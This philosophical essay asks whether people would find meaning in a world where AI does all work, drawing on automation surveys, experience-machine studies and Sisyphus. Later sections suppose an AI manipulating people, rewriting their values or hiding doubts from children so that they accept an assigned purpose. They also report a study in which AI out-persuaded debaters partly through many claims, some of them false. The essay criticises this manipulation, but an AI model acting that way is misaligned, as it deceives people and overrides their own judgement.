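O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that automation would take only the jobs people dislike. That was a reasonable hope ten years ago, and people would lose little meaning if it came true. They used a survey of 2.7 million people that Payscale, a salary data company, carried out between 2013 and 2015. For each of 417 occupations, they averaged the percentage of workers who were satisfied with their jobs and the percentage who said yes to "Does your work make the world a better place?" They then compared these scores with two estimates of how easily machines could do each job.

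The first estimate, from 2013, was the probability that computers could take over a job. On average, jobs certain to be automated scored about 53 out of 100 and completely safe jobs about 70. The probability of automation accounted for 27% of the variation between jobs. The second estimate, from 2023, was the share of a job's tasks that a person could do at least twice as fast, and just as well, with the help of a language model and other software. The most exposed jobs scored slightly higher than the least exposed, by about five points, but exposure accounted for only 1% of the variation. So AI now threatens satisfying jobs, including teaching and therapy, about as much as others.

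The two estimates measure different things, so some of the change may come from the definitions rather than the technology. Workers can also be exposed without being replaced. A teacher who can mark essays in half the time may like her job more. And a superintelligence could do every job, so these figures are evidence about who might lose meaningful work first, not about how people would live afterwards.

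To learn what people find meaningful without work, researchers have to look at people who have already stopped working. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had depended on a textile factory before it closed. After the closure, the villagers had much more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. The women were much busier because they still had households to run, on very little money.

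Marienthal is a frightening picture of life without work, but its people had also lost their wages and their standing. They lived on meagre benefits that could run out, whereas everyone is rich in the future that Bostrom imagines. Scripter quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thinks people take a regular pay cheque as a sign that they are valued members of society. Studies of unemployment are evidence about the transitional period that concerns Scripter, when most people still have jobs. In a society without jobs, nobody would look down on anyone for not having one.

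O'Neill and colleagues mention other effects of losing a job, such as poorer health, lower self-esteem, less involvement in the community, and a greater risk of divorce and suicide. They call these non-economic effects, but a lack of money may still cause some of them, as when a couple divorces after a year of arguing about the rent.

Retired people are a better comparison, because many have a secure income and people generally don't think less of them for not working. O'Neill and colleagues regard them as a hopeful example, since they turn to community, care, learning, nature and civic life. But people who love their work tend to stay, while others leave because they are ill or have come to hate it, so retired and working people may have differed before any of them retired. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying people who had to stop at a fixed age. Even then, pensioners may feel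 that they have earned their rest after forty years of work, and people born into a world without work would have no such past.

Asking people directly how they would feel in such a world raises a different problem, because they can only predict the answer, as they do when they say whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine. A man who tells a pollster in 2026 that his life would be empty without his job is probably imagining himself at home on a Monday while his friends are at work. He might adjust to a world without jobs far better than he expects. Another man who looks forward to fishing every day might be miserable by the second winter. Polls about AI and people's sense of purpose are therefore good evidence of what people fear or hope for now, but much weaker evidence of how they would live.

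O'Neill and colleagues worry that simply having governments pay everyone an income could create a "meaning vacuum". They suggest using the wealth that AI creates to fund jobs that society needs, such as mental health support and restoring the environment. This is sensible as long as the jobs need people. Once machines could do them better, the jobs would become artificial purposes, and the people who held them might start to doubt that they were helping anyone.

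### Would people refuse a purpose from above?

None of these studies offered people a purpose set by a creator or an AI and asked whether they would accept it. But their results do count against the simplest version of the premise, that people refuse a purpose just because it comes from someone else. If that were true, half of the people in Northern Ireland in 1991 could hardly have answered as they did.

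Experiments in which participants judged other people's lives partly support Nozick's narrower claim that not just *any* purpose would do. Participants cared whether a person's goals were valuable, whether she was competent and whether she behaved morally, which overlap with his conditions. The dictionary cases count against the claim, because participants saw some meaning in enjoying a task that achieved nothing. They might also see some meaning in the lives of a species that existed to fix a leaky tap and loved doing it.

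Researchers could test Nozick's conditions more directly with stories like the one about the distant hospitals. Some participants would read the version in which people have to find correct answers, and others the one in which only the electrical field matters. In half of the stories, people would know about their role and be free to refuse it. If participants thought life equally meaningful in every version, that would suggest most people don't care about the last of Nozick's conditions on a role. Participants would still be judging an imaginary role, and people who had served in a real one for ten years might answer differently.

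Until someone does this, the evidence supports only a guess. Many people would probably accept a purpose from an AI if it seemed good to them, they took it up willingly and they could see that they were helping someone. People who think that meaning has to be self-made might be harder to persuade. There is less reason to expect people to reject a pointless purpose once they enjoyed it.

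## If AI could make people accept a purpose, would that settle the matter?

If people would accept a pointless purpose once they enjoyed it, an AI would not have to find them a good one. It could talk them into accepting a purpose, bring up their children to accept it, or alter their brains so that it satisfied them. They might then sincerely say that their lives had meaning and still be wrong. Nozick meant his experience machine to show that the feelings of a good life are not enough.

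### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, without knowing it. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay outside to look after them.

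Nozick thought we would refuse, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want to be open to a deeper reality than a world people have made up. If these reasons are good, hedonism is false. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, so they should think the machine offers an excellent life.

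In 1989, Nozick added that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. He therefore thought the experience machine was inadequate for a reason that doesn't depend on what people happen to want. If contact with reality mattered only because we wanted it, an AI could remove the want, and we would then lose nothing by entering the machine.

He also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result they would have produced themselves. He found these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. An AI that altered people to suit a purpose would be a worse kind of transformation machine, because the AI would choose their new character instead of letting them choose it.

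### What people say about the machine

Many philosophers believed the thought experiment decisively refuted hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found 28 philosophers who had said in print that it succeeded. Nozick was right that most people would reject the machine. In a study Weijers published in 2014, 84% of participants rejected the original version. But about a third of those who rejected it seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

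In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students whether they would want to unplug if they learned that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when their real lives were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, according to Weijers's 2018 workshop talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Still, half of the last group would have turned down a real life of luxury, which is odd if people refuse Nozick's machine simply because they value reality.

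De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, supports it with an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. But staying in De Brigard's machine isn't obviously irrational, because leaving would mean losing everyone you know. In his 2018 talk, Weijers reported that 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Among 101 others, who were told to suppose that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. People's apparent attachment to reality may therefore partly reflect their attachment to particular people.

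In 2014, Weijers tried to write an experience machine story in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, has enjoyed the machine far more, and must now choose one for good. Of 82 participants, 55% said the machine would be better for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that these participants might still value reality but think Boris's extra happiness outweighed it. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality.

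The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that when everything else is equal, even a slight preference for reality would decide the choice. His result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

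Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill in 2018. Only 29% of their participants would have used the machine, but 53% would have taken an "experience pill" that gave them the same sort of pleasure. Someone who takes the pill still sees her real friends and does her real work. Only her feelings about them change, and those feelings no longer fit her situation. So the participants' greater willingness to take the pill does not show that most people are indifferent to reality.

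Together these studies weaken the argument against hedonism, because people may refuse the experience machine for reasons that have little to do with the value of reality. They do not show that Nozick was wrong about that value, since a survey cannot settle what is worth wanting. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, though they know these worlds are virtual and the friends they make there are real people.

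The studies also suggest that it might not be hard for an AI to get people to accept a purpose. If people tend to prefer whatever life they are already in, children who grew up with an assigned purpose would probably keep it, and their loyalty would be little evidence of its worth. An AI that changed people's attitudes but left them in the real world would be offering something more like the pill, which about half of the participants would have taken.

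### Sisyphus and the pill

Richard Taylor's Sisyphus, whom the gods have given a desire to roll stones, has in effect taken the pill. But he pushes a real stone up a real hill, unlike someone in a tank who only has the experience of doing so. If his life still lacks meaning, the reason can't be that his experience is an illusion.

A simple subjectivist would say that Sisyphus's life is full of meaning, because he wants above all to roll stones and will do so for ever. On this view, it doesn't matter that the gods gave him the desire. Stricter subjectivists, who also require him to judge that stone-rolling is worth valuing, could rule out a craving he resented, but the gods could give him that judgement too. A subjectivist could insist that meaning requires being true to oneself, and that the gods have replaced the old Sisyphus. But a strict upbringing also forms a person's deepest concerns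 without her consent, so the subjectivist would have to explain why concerns formed that way can give a life meaning if those implanted by the gods can't.

An objectivist would say that the substance has only made Sisyphus happier. If the gods wanted to give his life meaning, they should have changed the work, for example by letting him use the stones to build a harbour wall.

Wolf agrees that loving a futile task is not enough to make a life meaningful, but on her view an injection that changed what someone cares about could sometimes help. Suppose Sisyphus is bored building a wall that will shelter sailors. If the gods made him care about the sailors, he would be engaged in work that is worth doing. It seems right that a change in someone's feelings can add meaning to her life when her life already contains something that deserves those feelings.

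Nozick's conditions offer less protection than they seem to, because an AI could make almost any role meet them by changing what people prize in themselves. The conditions require a role to draw on the qualities we prize, for the reasons we prize them. Suppose the gods also rewrite Sisyphus's idea of what is best in himself, so that he admires strong shoulders and unquestioning patience more than anything else, because they keep stones moving. His role then meets the conditions. An AI could likewise make people who served as food for travellers take pride in how good they tasted.

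The other conditions are harder to satisfy by changing people's minds. No change in Sisyphus's mind would make the stones useful, and people who take pride in their flavour would still be eaten. The same is true of the two conditions about what we prize, if they refer to qualities that people have *good reason* to prize. But Sisyphus's sense of what counts as a good reason would have changed too, so he would conclude that his role met all the conditions. An outsider could still use Nozick's conditions to criticise the role, but they would no longer protect the people in it.

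### Fourteen minutes of conversation

AI can already change people's opinions, though nobody can yet inject a love of stones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June and has since been revised. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

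The AI moved participants 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. Even in a rematch, after practising against the AI and studying its methods, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person.

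The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters they had coached.

These results are good evidence that AI can beat skilled strangers at changing opinions in a short written exchange, but much weaker evidence that it could give anyone a purpose. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody tried to change what they lived for. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. An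 AI that talked to a child every day for fifteen years might have a far more lasting influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, though they say others should.

### Manipulation and moral learning

An AI that knew more than we do about what is worth doing should be able to change our minds, so changing our minds can't be wrong in itself. The retired teacher who learned sign language could check the AI's advice for herself, and the advice would have failed if no deaf children had needed her. Being open to that kind of check is a large part of what makes such advice honest teaching rather than manipulation, which works about as well for a worthless purpose as for a good one.

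By this standard, the AI's success in the experiments is worrying. The number of claims it made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. A persuader can also mislead using only true claims, by choosing them carefully and sending them faster than people can think about them. To give people good reasons for what they believe, an AI might have to write less, wait for objections, and persuade fewer people.

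Using a drug rather than an argument to change what someone cares about isn't always manipulation. Suppose a severely depressed man has stopped caring about his daughter, and a drug restores his interest in her. The drug lets him respond again to someone who was worth caring about all along. Sisyphus's substance, by contrast, would have made him love the stone whatever it did, even if it rolled down each night and crushed somebody's house.

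Upbringing can be manipulative too, but it doesn't have to be. Parents teach children to be kind long before the children can follow an argument for it. This isn't manipulation if the parents also teach them to ask questions and let them hear from people who disagree. An AI could give children a purpose in the same way. But if it hid everything that might make them doubt that purpose, their acceptance would be worth very little.

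### Asking before and afterwards

One proposed test of whether a change to a person is legitimate is whether they would have endorsed it beforehand. This would protect people from an AI that rewrote them against their will. But many people have learned something important that they would once have refused to learn. A slave-owner who came to see slavery as an abomination might have been horrified, ten years earlier, to hear what he would become. The test is also too easy to pass. Sisyphus, facing an eternity of hated labour, would probably beg for a substance that made him want to do it, and an AI could persuade people to consent before it changed them. The test can't be applied to upbringing, because a child has no settled earlier views to consult.

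We could instead ask people whether they still accept the purpose once they know exactly what caused them to accept it. This works well against ordinary deception. A man who joined a cause because of forged photographs will often leave when he learns about the forgery. The test fails when the change has also altered the standards by which the person judges. If Sisyphus learns about the substance, he will thank the gods for it. The test can also reject good changes. A woman might learn that her favourite teacher had praised her only because the school paid him to recruit astronomers, and be so disgusted that she gave up astronomy, though it was as worthwhile as ever.

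Requiring both kinds of endorsement doesn't solve the problem, because Sisyphus would give both. His agreement may show that the gods did him no wrong, which matters, but it can't show that rolling stones is worth doing.

A third test is whether the person would give up the purpose if she learned that it was worthless or harmful. The sign-language teacher passes, but Sisyphus fails because he would go on loving the stone whatever he learned about it. The test only works, though, if she can still recognise what is worthless. If an AI had taught her to measure worth by obedience, she might carefully judge her purpose by the wrong standard. Not every attachment should depend on such evidence either, since a mother does not need to keep checking whether her son deserves her love.

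The remaining possibility is to ask people whom the AI has not altered. They could see what is wrong with Sisyphus's standards because they don't share them. But they would have biases of their own, including a preference for the life they know. Europeans in 1600 would have rejected much of what we think we have since learned about slavery and the equality of women. Unaltered people would therefore be more useful as critics than as final judges. They could ask an AI's contented followers what the purpose achieves and who is worse off because of it. The followers would have to be free to hear these questions and to leave.
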